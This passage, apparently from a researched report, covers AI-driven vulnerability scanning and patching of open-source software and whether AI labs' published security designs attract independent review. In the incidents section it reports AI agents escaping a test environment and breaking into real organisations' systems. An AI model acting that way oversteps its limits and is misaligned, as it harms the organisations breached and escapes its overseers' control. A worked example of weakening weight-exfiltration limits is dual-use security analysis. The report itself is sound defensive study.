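One of the 26 flaws was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Years of volunteer review, several commissioned audits and the existing fuzzing had failed to find it, and Google believes that no test program written by a human up to then could have found it. The flaw could make a program read or write outside its allotted memory, but OpenSSL (2024) rated its severity low because vulnerable applications were unlikely to exist.

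Another of the flaws was in cJSON, a library for reading a common data format. A human had already written a test program for the function containing the flaw, but the AI's version exposed it by using the function differently. Twenty-six vulnerabilities are few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had reported by then. But they are strong evidence that the human effort needed to write varied tests accounted for much of the earlier limit, because the new programs found flaws that a great deal of computing had missed.

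### Patches written by AI

On 29 July 2026 Google also began supplying fixes. Kilian and Ingram, who work for Google, explain that when OSS-Fuzz finds a suitable vulnerability, it passes the source code and details of the crash to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender looks for the underlying cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its other tests. During the trial, Google's engineers review each patch before the maintainers see it.

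The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Projects can opt out, and Google says it sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram argue that fuzzing is a good starting point for automatic repair because almost all its reports are genuine, whereas AI tools that only read code raise many false alarms. A reproducible crash also gives the system a way to test its patch.

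A patch can pass that test without fixing the underlying bug. Suppose OSS-Fuzz reports that the picture library crashes on a file with a four-byte caption and a stated length of 200. A patch that rejected any length above 100 would stop this crash, but the same caption with a stated length of 50 would still make the library read beyond its data. A correct patch would compare the stated length with the number of bytes present. CodeMender is meant to find the underlying bug, but a maintainer still has to judge whether it has succeeded, and Kilian and Ingram did not say how many patches maintainers had accepted.

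The patches may also do little for the bugs that maintainers have been slowest to fix. Of the 5,148 unfixed bugs in Ding and Le Goues's sample, 52% were flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably cause the failure. A system would struggle to show that it had fixed these bugs. In another 18%, the program took too long or ran out of memory. These failures differ from the memory errors that CodeMender repairs for OSS-Fuzz.

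## AI scanning of open code and the shortage of people to fix it

CodeMender repairs flaws that a fuzzer has already found. Other AI systems search for flaws by reading the code, and companies have now used them on more than a thousand open-source projects. These systems find flaws much faster than people can check and patch them.

### How an AI system reviews code

An AI scanner combines a language model with a program, known as a harness, that supplies code, tools and instructions. Designs vary, but the work goes roughly as follows:

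1. The harness divides the code among several copies of the model and tells them what an attacker might try.
2. Each copy reads its part, follows data that an attacker could control from one function to the next, and proposes a flaw where the program trusts that data too much.
3. The same copy or another one tries to confirm the flaw, ideally by writing an input that triggers it and running the program.
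4. The model writes a report that explains the flaw, rates its severity and often suggests a patch.

SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the reading and checking steps in Anthropic's commercial scanner. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that Microsoft's MDASH uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them.

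In the earlier example of a picture library, a fuzzer needed about 6,100 attempts to get past the check for the letters PIC. A model can read that check and write a file that begins with PIC and states a length of 200 for a four-byte caption. One run with AddressSanitizer then confirms the flaw.

Reading also exposes flaws that cause no crash. Anthropic (2026) lists several in wolfSSL, an encryption library, on the dashboard where it tracks its reports. One function decrypted messages without checking the tag that shows whether anyone has altered them. Another accepted a forged signature whose two numbers were both zero. Most of the CVEs on the dashboard, however, are memory errors, which fuzzers also look for.

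A test can prove that a program fails without showing that an attacker could realistically cause the failure. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words about QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. The report included a test that corrupted the data sent when a running virtual machine moves to another computer, which made the receiving end shut down. Bennée found the text persuasive but could not tell whether the problem was critical, and thought a specialist would have to decide.

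AI models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### What AISLE found in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL released patches for twelve vulnerabilities, all reported by the security company AISLE. Tomas Mraz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, confirmed this in AISLE's announcement (2026) and praised the quality of the reports. AISLE's AI system found the flaws, and its researchers checked them and in several cases also supplied patches. The most serious, rated high severity, might have let an attacker run code remotely. AISLE had already found three others in 2025.

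Three of the twelve reportedly date from 1998–2000. If so, they survived for about 25 years in code anyone could read, despite the attention after Heartbleed, several commissioned audits and years of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz. The auditors may never have read those lines.

These finds show that neither paid nor unpaid reviewers had come close to finding all the flaws in OpenSSL. The earlier review was not necessarily poor, since people had reported 177 other vulnerabilities by the end of 2019. AI reviewers also miss flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists a later OpenSSL flaw, rated critical, in a function that checks signed messages. AISLE's system overlooked that flaw unless it entered the code after AISLE's analysis.

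OpenSSL did not pay AISLE, so this was volunteer review, done by a company with a product to sell.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched a much larger search, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. The company gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke HAWK, to search their own software. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

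Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports results up to 22 May. By then the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. The model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

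The next table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
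| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% probably does not apply to all 37,966 candidates, because the firms check the ones that look most serious first. It also does not apply to everything maintainers received, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

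Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, while the share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Maintainers may not have had time to answer some of the newer reports, but the drop is what one would expect if they were falling behind.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck saw "a staggering failure" in the November figures. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. He added that since September, Anthropic had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

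The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, not its dashboard. The ledger has 7,349 entries, most showing little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered a finding. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only after the private disclosure period ends, so the ledger is a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed. The dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, up from the 421 VulnCheck had noted in an earlier post, so the increase was 208 rather than 15.

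Even 629 may be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search for the patch with Claude. Garrity's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic has 442 entries, about twice the number of fixes he took from the ledger.

Garrity also cited about 1,670 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. When Anthropic removed these from its totals in November, the number of reports to maintainers fell. The duplicates show that Anthropic had overcounted its findings, but they give little indication of whether other people had found the flaws first.

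He had better reason to doubt the 94.2% figure. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The percentage therefore measures how often the flaws the model reports are real, but a maintainer may care more about whether they are new and worth fixing.

Garrity knew of attackers using only two of the 442 CVEs. One was an SQL injection flaw in the publishing program Ghost, the same textbook type used in the code review experiments. He treats the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may be, but the number could also be low because defenders are patching the flaws in time, or because many of the CVEs are only months old.

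His main complaint still applies with the corrected count. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws its models found.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

After triage, a maintainer has to design a patch that does not break anything else, test it and release it. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic's outside firms are also a bottleneck. By November, they had confirmed thousands of flaws that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer.

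More accurate reports can make the maintainer's problem worse. If r reports arrive each week, each takes t hours to triage, a share p of them is valid, and each valid one takes f hours to fix, the weekly work is

W = r × (t + p × f).

Suppose triaging a report takes 45 minutes and fixing a valid one takes five hours. Three reports a week, 10% of them valid, would take just under four hours. Twenty reports a week would take 20 hours if 5% were valid and 105 hours if 90% were. In the second case, a volunteer with ten hours a week would deal with about two reports and fall 18 further behind every week.

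Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three security reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once (Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026)). He said many of the people sending them could no longer answer maintainers' questions about the flaws. Bennée saw reports to QEMU climb from about March 2026. One person filed 120 plausible reports within minutes. QEMU had routed its security reports through a single volunteer. This became unsustainable, so in June it opened them to more of the project's members.

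GitHub observes in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) that a reporter may get credit for a CVE while the maintainer gets the work. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors ask an AI model to pick a project, find a problem and write a fix so that their profiles will impress employers. They can do this without ever having used the software. Credit was one of the conditions that made volunteer review work in NIST's contests, but attackers there had to do months of skilled work to earn it.

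Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports to give them more time to write patches. Slowing down protects maintainers from overwork but leaves users exposed for longer, and somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime. VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. In another case, described in VulnCheck's June post, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If two companies can find the same flaw, an attacker with a similar model can find it too.

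Organisations with paid staff have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that customers using its commercial scanner with a weaker model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that time, it knew of only 97 patches for vulnerabilities it had found in open-source code. These companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since nobody outside the companies checked what they counted as a vulnerability.

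### Sending reports that nobody has checked

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service modelled on OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers of important projects can apply for regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and the reports come straight from the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, remarks that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it solves one for maintainers depends on how much time they have. Anthropic seems to agree, since its own *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws, which excludes the projects most in need of help.

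*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had professional testers examine 97 findings before disclosure, all rated high or critical, from 48 projects. The testers judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports that included a working attack, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

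Curl's maintainers were less impressed. They enrolled in late October and on 5 November received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

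Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but much too long, and that they far too often labeled findings as vulnerabilities. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

Three differences help reconcile the curl result with Anthropic's test. The testers judged findings that the model had rated serious, while curl had none of those, perhaps because so many people had already searched its code. Curl had also just raised its standard for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability. Finally, the judges differed, since an outside tester checks whether a flaw is real, while a maintainer who knows how people use the program can dismiss one that would never matter in practice.

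Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. In May, after an earlier scan of curl, he had written that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", SecurityWeek reported. He had no doubt that AI tools find bugs, but he saw no sign that Mythos was much better at it than the others.

### Sending fixes

GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft instead did more of the work before contacting anyone. In a pilot, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

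*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes how a Microsoft model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone wrote to the maintainers. The manual checking took about two days per project on average. If that is the total working time, it comes to about an hour per report sent.

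By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached a released version. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said he normally needs 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before he can start on a fix, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

Maintainers had fixed 56% of the flaws in the pilot, against 12% of those Anthropic had reported. The choice of projects may explain part of the gap. GitHub and Microsoft picked six that were already receiving support from a GitHub fund, while Anthropic had written to 680, many of which presumably had nobody free to fix the flaws. The pilot projects also received an average of 16 or 17 reports each, which an active team can manage. A fairer test would randomly assign maintainers to receive either the reports alone or the same reports with fixes. Until then,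 the pilot is encouraging evidence for spending money on checking and repair, but it gives a weak estimate of how much difference that makes.

### Credits and cash

AI companies have given open-source projects much more in computing credits than in cash. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing and $4 million for direct donations to open-source security organisations, according to *Project Glasswing puts AI to work on software bugs*. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Cash makes up about 3% of the combined $139 million.

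| | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | up to $100 million | usage credits |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | usage credits |
| Donations to security organisations | $4 million | cash |

A credit can only be spent on Anthropic's models, so a maintainer can't use it for living expenses. It also costs Anthropic less than its face value. The first $100 million was for the whole programme, whose partners include large companies searching their own products, so only part of it helped open-source projects. The $4 million went to organisations, which may or may not pass it on to the people who write patches.

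Credits can still help with repair. TNW (2026) reports that the August fund will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But a person has to approve every patch, and credits do not pay for that person's time.

$4 million would buy 16,000 hours of work at the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers once charged. OSTIF has provided about that many hours through all its audits since 2015. This would allow just over three hours for each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, which might cover triage and the simpler fixes.

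AI firms also supplied part of the $12.5 million that the Linux Foundation announced in March, and GitHub offers free security tools to more than 280,000 maintainers, according to SecurityBrief. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports, which is closer to what they say they need than another scan.

### Whether cheap models make unpaid review common

Companies found these flaws by paying for capable models and for people to check the output, after the flaws had been open to readers for years or decades. A defender of Linus's Law could still claim the results as a late success for openness, because AISLE and Anthropic could scan OpenSSL without permission, while only the owner of a closed program can arrange for a model to read its source code.

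The cost of a search may now be falling far enough to change this. In the example based on Varian's model, a week of expert review cost $8,000, and only the bank, with $200,000 at stake, had reason to buy any. If an AI model could do the same work for $20, a firm with $500 at stake would have as much reason to pay as the bank did, since the benefit would be 25 times the cost in both cases. Any of the 1,000 firms could then afford the review, as could a student or a hobbyist.

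Something like this is already happening to well-known projects. Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 by November, compared with 87 that its bounty paid for in the more than six years before it ended in January. He expects that somebody else with a good model would have found the flaws in Anthropic's 45 reports if Anthropic had not. The share of curl's reports that are valid has also risen. Under 5% described a real vulnerability in 2025, while the average for 2026 is above the 11% in Anthropic's batch. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that GitHub's private channel for reporting vulnerabilities is also seeing record use.

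Unpaid searching has therefore become common, at least for well-known software. It is less clear whether it has reached obscure libraries. People who want to improve their CVs have little reason to choose them, and OSS Scanner gives priority to established and widely used projects. Running a cheap scan also takes much less work than reading the result, which the maintainer has to do.

Curl is now testing whether publishing vulnerability reports can attract help with that second job. Under a new policy, Stenberg posted all 45 of Anthropic's reports before the team had assessed them, and he has invited anyone to comment on them, propose fixes or review other people's fixes. Attackers can read the reports too. That risk is tolerable when nearly every flaw is trivial, but it would be reckless to publish a flaw like Heartbleed this way.

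## Would an AI lab that published its security design get expert review for free?

Curl's maintainers could invite strangers to check Anthropic's reports because anyone can download curl and run it. An AI lab that published its security design would give outsiders a description of its protections, but not the systems they protect. Experts comment on such descriptions for free, and some attack the systems themselves. The closest cases suggest that a leading lab could expect plenty of both. They give much less reason to expect volunteers to review a design component by component, which Meta and Google paid specialists to do.

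### What a reader can check on paper

Suppose a lab's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, take up 1,000 gigabytes. The lab's security design limits the data leaving the network where it keeps them to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would then need 100 days to copy the weights, which gives the lab time to notice. A reader can check this reasoning and look for gaps. If the limit applies separately to each of ten servers, a thief who controls all ten needs only ten days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to two and a half days.

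But the reader can't tell whether the lab has switched the limit on, whether an engineer exempted a backup server last month, or whether anyone looks at the alarms. Other parts of a design have the same problem.

| The design states that | A reader can ask | Only someone with access can find out |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave | Is that slow enough to catch a thief? | Is the limit on everywhere? |
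| Two employees must approve access to the weights | Could one person control both accounts? | Do colleagues approve requests without reading them? |
| Servers run only software the lab has signed | Who can sign software? | What are the servers running today? |
| Outside suppliers cannot reach the weights | Does a supplier manage the staff's passwords? | Which suppliers' accounts still work? |

Code has some of these gaps too, but outsiders can close more of them. Carné de Carnavalet rebuilt TrueCrypt from its source and showed that the official program matched. Outsiders can't check a security design this way, because they can't rebuild a company's network from a description of it. Open projects also publish every change to their code, while a published security design may be out of date within months without readers knowing.

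Experts can review a design from a document alone when it specifies everything that matters. Academics examined drafts of TLS 1.3, the encryption protocol that OpenSSL later adopted. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues, whom the designers had not hired, found that one proposed way for users to prove their identity would have let an attacker impersonate them. The final version avoided the flaw. A protocol is a set of exact rules for exchanging messages, so a researcher can prove from the rules alone that an attack would work. A company's account of its security is seldom so exact, and much of it concerns what employees are supposed to do.

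Companies sometimes pay for a review of a design alone. NCC Group (2024) assessed how a Google service for encrypting cloud disks handles its keys, using only documents about the architecture, not the source code. At Google's request, the reviewers left some details out of the public report. They concluded that Google had designed the service with security in mind from the start. This is useful evidence that the design makes sense, but not that Google's programmers implemented it correctly. For another Google service, Confidential Space, NCC Group's *Public Report* describes a review that consisted mainly of tests on the running system, so the testers could use Google's documents without having to trust them.

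### Apple, Meta and Google

Apple, Meta and Google each run a service that handles AI requests from people's phones on the company's servers while promising that even the company can't read them. To keep that promise believable, they use remote attestation, which narrows the gap between a published design and the running system. Details differ, but it works roughly like this:

1. The company records a hash of each version of its server software in a public log.
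2. When a server starts, its hardware computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved ones.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. If they don't, the phone sends nothing.

If the hardware is sound and the hash covers everything that affects security, an expert who has examined the approved version has good reason to believe that phones will talk only to servers running it.

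Apple gave outsiders the most to work with. For its Private Cloud Compute service, it released documents, some source code and a virtual research environment that runs on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can download each release, start it on their own machine, send requests to demonstration models, and modify and debug the software. According to SecurityWeek, the published source includes the code that checks attestations and a component that filters logs so they don't leak users' data. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* notes that the code came under a limited-use licence for analysis, so it is not open source in the sense used here.

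Apple also offered bounties of up to $1 million, according to TechRadar's *Apple opens up Private Cloud Compute to security researchers*. It is unclear how many people have examined the system, for a reward or otherwise, or what they found. Apple's offer met most of the conditions under which volunteers had reviewed other work, but as with any bounty, a lack of reported flaws would not show that experts had looked.

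Meta published its design in April 2025. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) required that users and security researchers be able to verify the company's guarantees for themselves. Meta had already hired NCC Group in January for a review that took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. That is nearly six times the average for an OSTIF audit. Meta also hired Trail of Bits, which assigned six consultants to review the design, infrastructure and code, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

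heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 issues across the two reports, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits, though the sum may include some flaws twice. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its 28 as high severity. One was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness. In a system with this fault, a phone may be unable to tell a statement the hardware has just signed from an old one that somebody recorded.

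In a medium-severity finding, Trail of Bits reported that changes of encryption key could reveal to Meta whose phone a request came from. Another company, Fastly, passes on users' requests to hide this from Meta. But if a service gives one user a key that nobody else has, any request encrypted with that key must come from that user. A careful reader might spot such a weakness in a document that explained how phones get their keys, but the document would not show that programmers had forgotten to write a check in the code.

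Several of the flaws undermined WhatsApp's privacy protections, and Meta patched them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. Suppose the hash covers a server's program but not a settings file the program reads at startup. An insider could change the settings to make the program keep copies of messages, and the hash would still match.

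The auditors did this work before launch. Volunteers can't begin until a company publishes something, by which time people may already depend on it.

Google was more open about relying on a hired reviewer. In its description of Private AI Compute, Google said that an external auditor had validated the design for the first release, and it promised to make deeper independent checks possible later. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says the firm first reviewed the architecture and then examined selected components in detail. Google's engineers supplied documents, pointed the reviewers to relevant code and answered questions in a dedicated chat. Even with that help, NCC Group (2025) noted limits to its coverage of several components, although it considered the coverage reasonable overall. A volunteer with only the published description would have had much less information.

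According to OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'*, NCC Group found that small timing differences might in theory reveal who had sent a request, though other traffic would make this difficult. It also found attestation flaws that could have let an attacker disrupt the service.

Volunteers may also have examined Meta's and Google's systems, but the most detailed public findings seem to come from the firms the companies hired. The companies have a commercial reason to make checking easy, because these systems protect users' messages and users who doubt the protection can stop using the service. An AI lab that protects its weights from theft has less to gain from letting strangers verify its security.

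### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In June 2024 OpenAI described how it secures the computers on which it develops its models, including by requiring several people to approve access to the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic described stricter protections for its weights, including approval by two people and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Both accounts are summaries and contain nothing an outsider could run. An expert could ask good questions about either but would need the company's help to check the answers. It is unclear whether anyone has given either a thorough technical review without pay.

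Anthropic's later publications have covered problems as well as plans. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September 2026 the company described its response to security incidents and introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data.

Anthropic's first account of three security incidents involving Claude drew free expert comment within a day. OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar said both companies' experiences showed that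 long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Anthropic got this informed criticism without commissioning it, but McKerchar was interpreting Anthropic's account of its records and would have needed to read the records themselves to check it.

### Two investigations that needed more than a document

On 26 October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through software Anthropic uses for sales, human resources and IT. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that, according to Cathedral, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Nothing in either side's account suggests that a published security design prompted the attempt.

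Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful route.

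The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly. Nobody had hired Cathedral, but Chowdhary writes that it ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and had not disclosed all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good research practice requires. Cathedral's report was still a draft, and outsiders have too little information to settle the dispute.

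The other investigation began when Anthropic granted access to METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. No outsider could have worked out the speed-up from a published security design.

METR studied the pace of research, not security, but a security reviewer would need the same kind of access. That access came with restrictions, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. It is unclear who paid for METR's work, so it can't count as an example of either paid or volunteer review.

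### What would attract volunteers, and what would put them off

A famous lab would get attention. Cathedral chose to test Anthropic, and Sophos published its comments on Anthropic's incidents a day after the company disclosed them. But outsiders look where they can get in or where something has already gone wrong. A document about protecting model weights might not cover the software that the sales team uses, so someone who reviewed it line by line could miss the route that Cathedral took. An attacker would look for any way in, including those outside the document's scope.

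Publicity gives security firms a reason to work for free. Tangermann reports that investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion within months of its founding and that at least three US federal agencies had hired it. A break-in at Anthropic is much better advertising for such a company than a careful report that a lab's design looks sound. Firms seeking publicity will therefore supply some valuable warnings but little reassurance, and they have a reason to make each warning sound as serious as possible.

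Academics can earn credit for subtler work, but they need to prove their results. When four researchers published their attack on HAWK, Saarinen could test it by building it, and he found that it did not perform as they expected. If a professor argued that one dishonest employee could get around a lab's two-person rule, and the lab replied that another safeguard prevents this, nobody outside the lab could tell who was right. The professor would find it hard to publish the argument as a paper. Apple's research environment avoids this problem for the software it includes. A lab could do something similar by publishing an exact protocol or a working copy of one component.

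Public concern may bring in money more readily than it brings in volunteers. Tangermann quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who reacted to Cathedral's report by warning that Chinese hackers might not be far behind. A worried government can hire reviewers or require a lab to admit them, but citizens with no security training can't do much with a design, even if they share the worry.

Even experts may hesitate if the law is unclear. Reading a published document is safe, but it doesn't give anyone permission to test the lab's servers. Cathedral had a disclosure programme to rely on and still ended up in a public dispute about its conduct. A startup with $160 million from investors can withstand such a dispute more easily than a graduate student can. A lab could reduce the risk by stating exactly which systems people may test and promising not to sue anyone who stays within those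 limits. But it could not give permission to test its suppliers' software, which was the entry point.

The number of qualified people is also limited. Meta's audit by NCC Group used specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI and took 115 person-days, or about half a working year for one person. Vranken's review of OpenVPN took a couple of weeks of spare time. People with these skills already have too much to do, judging by the backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects.

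AI agents may relieve some of this shortage. Cathedral's agents worked quickly, and a model can read a security design for a few dollars. But someone would have to check the model's comments, and for a private system only the lab's staff could do much of that. Curl's maintainers could at least test each of Anthropic's reports against the code. A lab that received thousands of plausible criticisms of its design might be as overloaded as an open-source project, but without volunteers able to help.

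Finally, volunteers want a response to their reviews. The security startup LayerX warned in April 2026 that anyone could turn Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into a tool for attacks. *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks* (Konrad, 2026) reports LayerX's complaint that Anthropic never responded. That is one company's account of one report, but a lab that publishes a design, unlike a designer in one of NIST's contests, has no obligation to answer its critics. An intrusion gets a reaction, as Cathedral's did, because a lab can't safely leave an intruder in its systems, but a lab can leave criticism of a document unanswered for years. Experts would have more reason to write criticisms if the lab promised to reply publicly to every serious one within, say, 60 days.

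### Whether paid reviewers can be independent

If a lab pays for its own review, it can choose a friendly firm, keep awkward systems out of scope and decide how much to publish. The firm may also want to be hired again. These are reasonable worries, but hired reviewers do not approve everything they see. Trail of Bits reported eight high-severity flaws to Meta and later wrote publicly about how those flaws had undermined the privacy of the system it reviewed. A security firm also has a reputation to protect, which would suffer if a volunteer found an obvious flaw soon after the firm had praised a system.

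Published audits are a biased sample, because companies can keep the embarrassing ones private. Suppose a lab hires three firms, and each independently has a 60% chance of finding a certain serious flaw. The chance that at least one firm misses it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, so a lab that publishes only the most favourable report can usually publish one that doesn't mention the flaw, even if all three firms are honest and competent. If the lab publishes all three reports, readers have a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of learning about the flaw.

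A lab can remove this bias by committing, before the work begins, to publication. The contract could let the firm release its report after a fixed period for repairs, and require it to state what it examined, how many days it spent and what the lab asked it to withhold. NCC Group disclosed some of this in its reports for Google. Readers know that the review of disk encryption did not include source code and that Google asked for omissions, so they can give the conclusions less weight.

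An intermediary such as OSTIF could choose the audit firm and follow up on repairs, so the firm's next contract would depend less on pleasing the lab. The intermediary may still depend on the lab's money. A fund supported by governments, charities or several rival companies would reduce that dependence, but the lab would still have to open its systems to reviewers.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that a reviewer can depend on a company for access and still criticise it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material from Anthropic, and acknowledged that METR's methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In May 2026, METR reviewed a later report's section on the risks of automated research and stated publicly that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR,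 2026). It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence and had shared only some of it with METR, so METR could not assess the rest.

Volunteer reviewers have their own interests. Cathedral sells security services, and Anthropic's attack on HAWK advertised its model. An expert who works for a rival lab might be tempted to exaggerate a flaw. Unpaid reviewers therefore need to disclose their interests and methods, as paid reviewers do.

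A public authority that decides whether a system can be used can both pay for a review and get the reviewers access. The Swiss Federal Chancellery chose its own experts to examine Swiss Post's redesigned voting system. Swiss Post needed official approval before cantons could use the system, so it had a strong reason to give the experts what they asked for. A charity could offer to pay equally good experts to review an AI lab, but the lab could turn them away.
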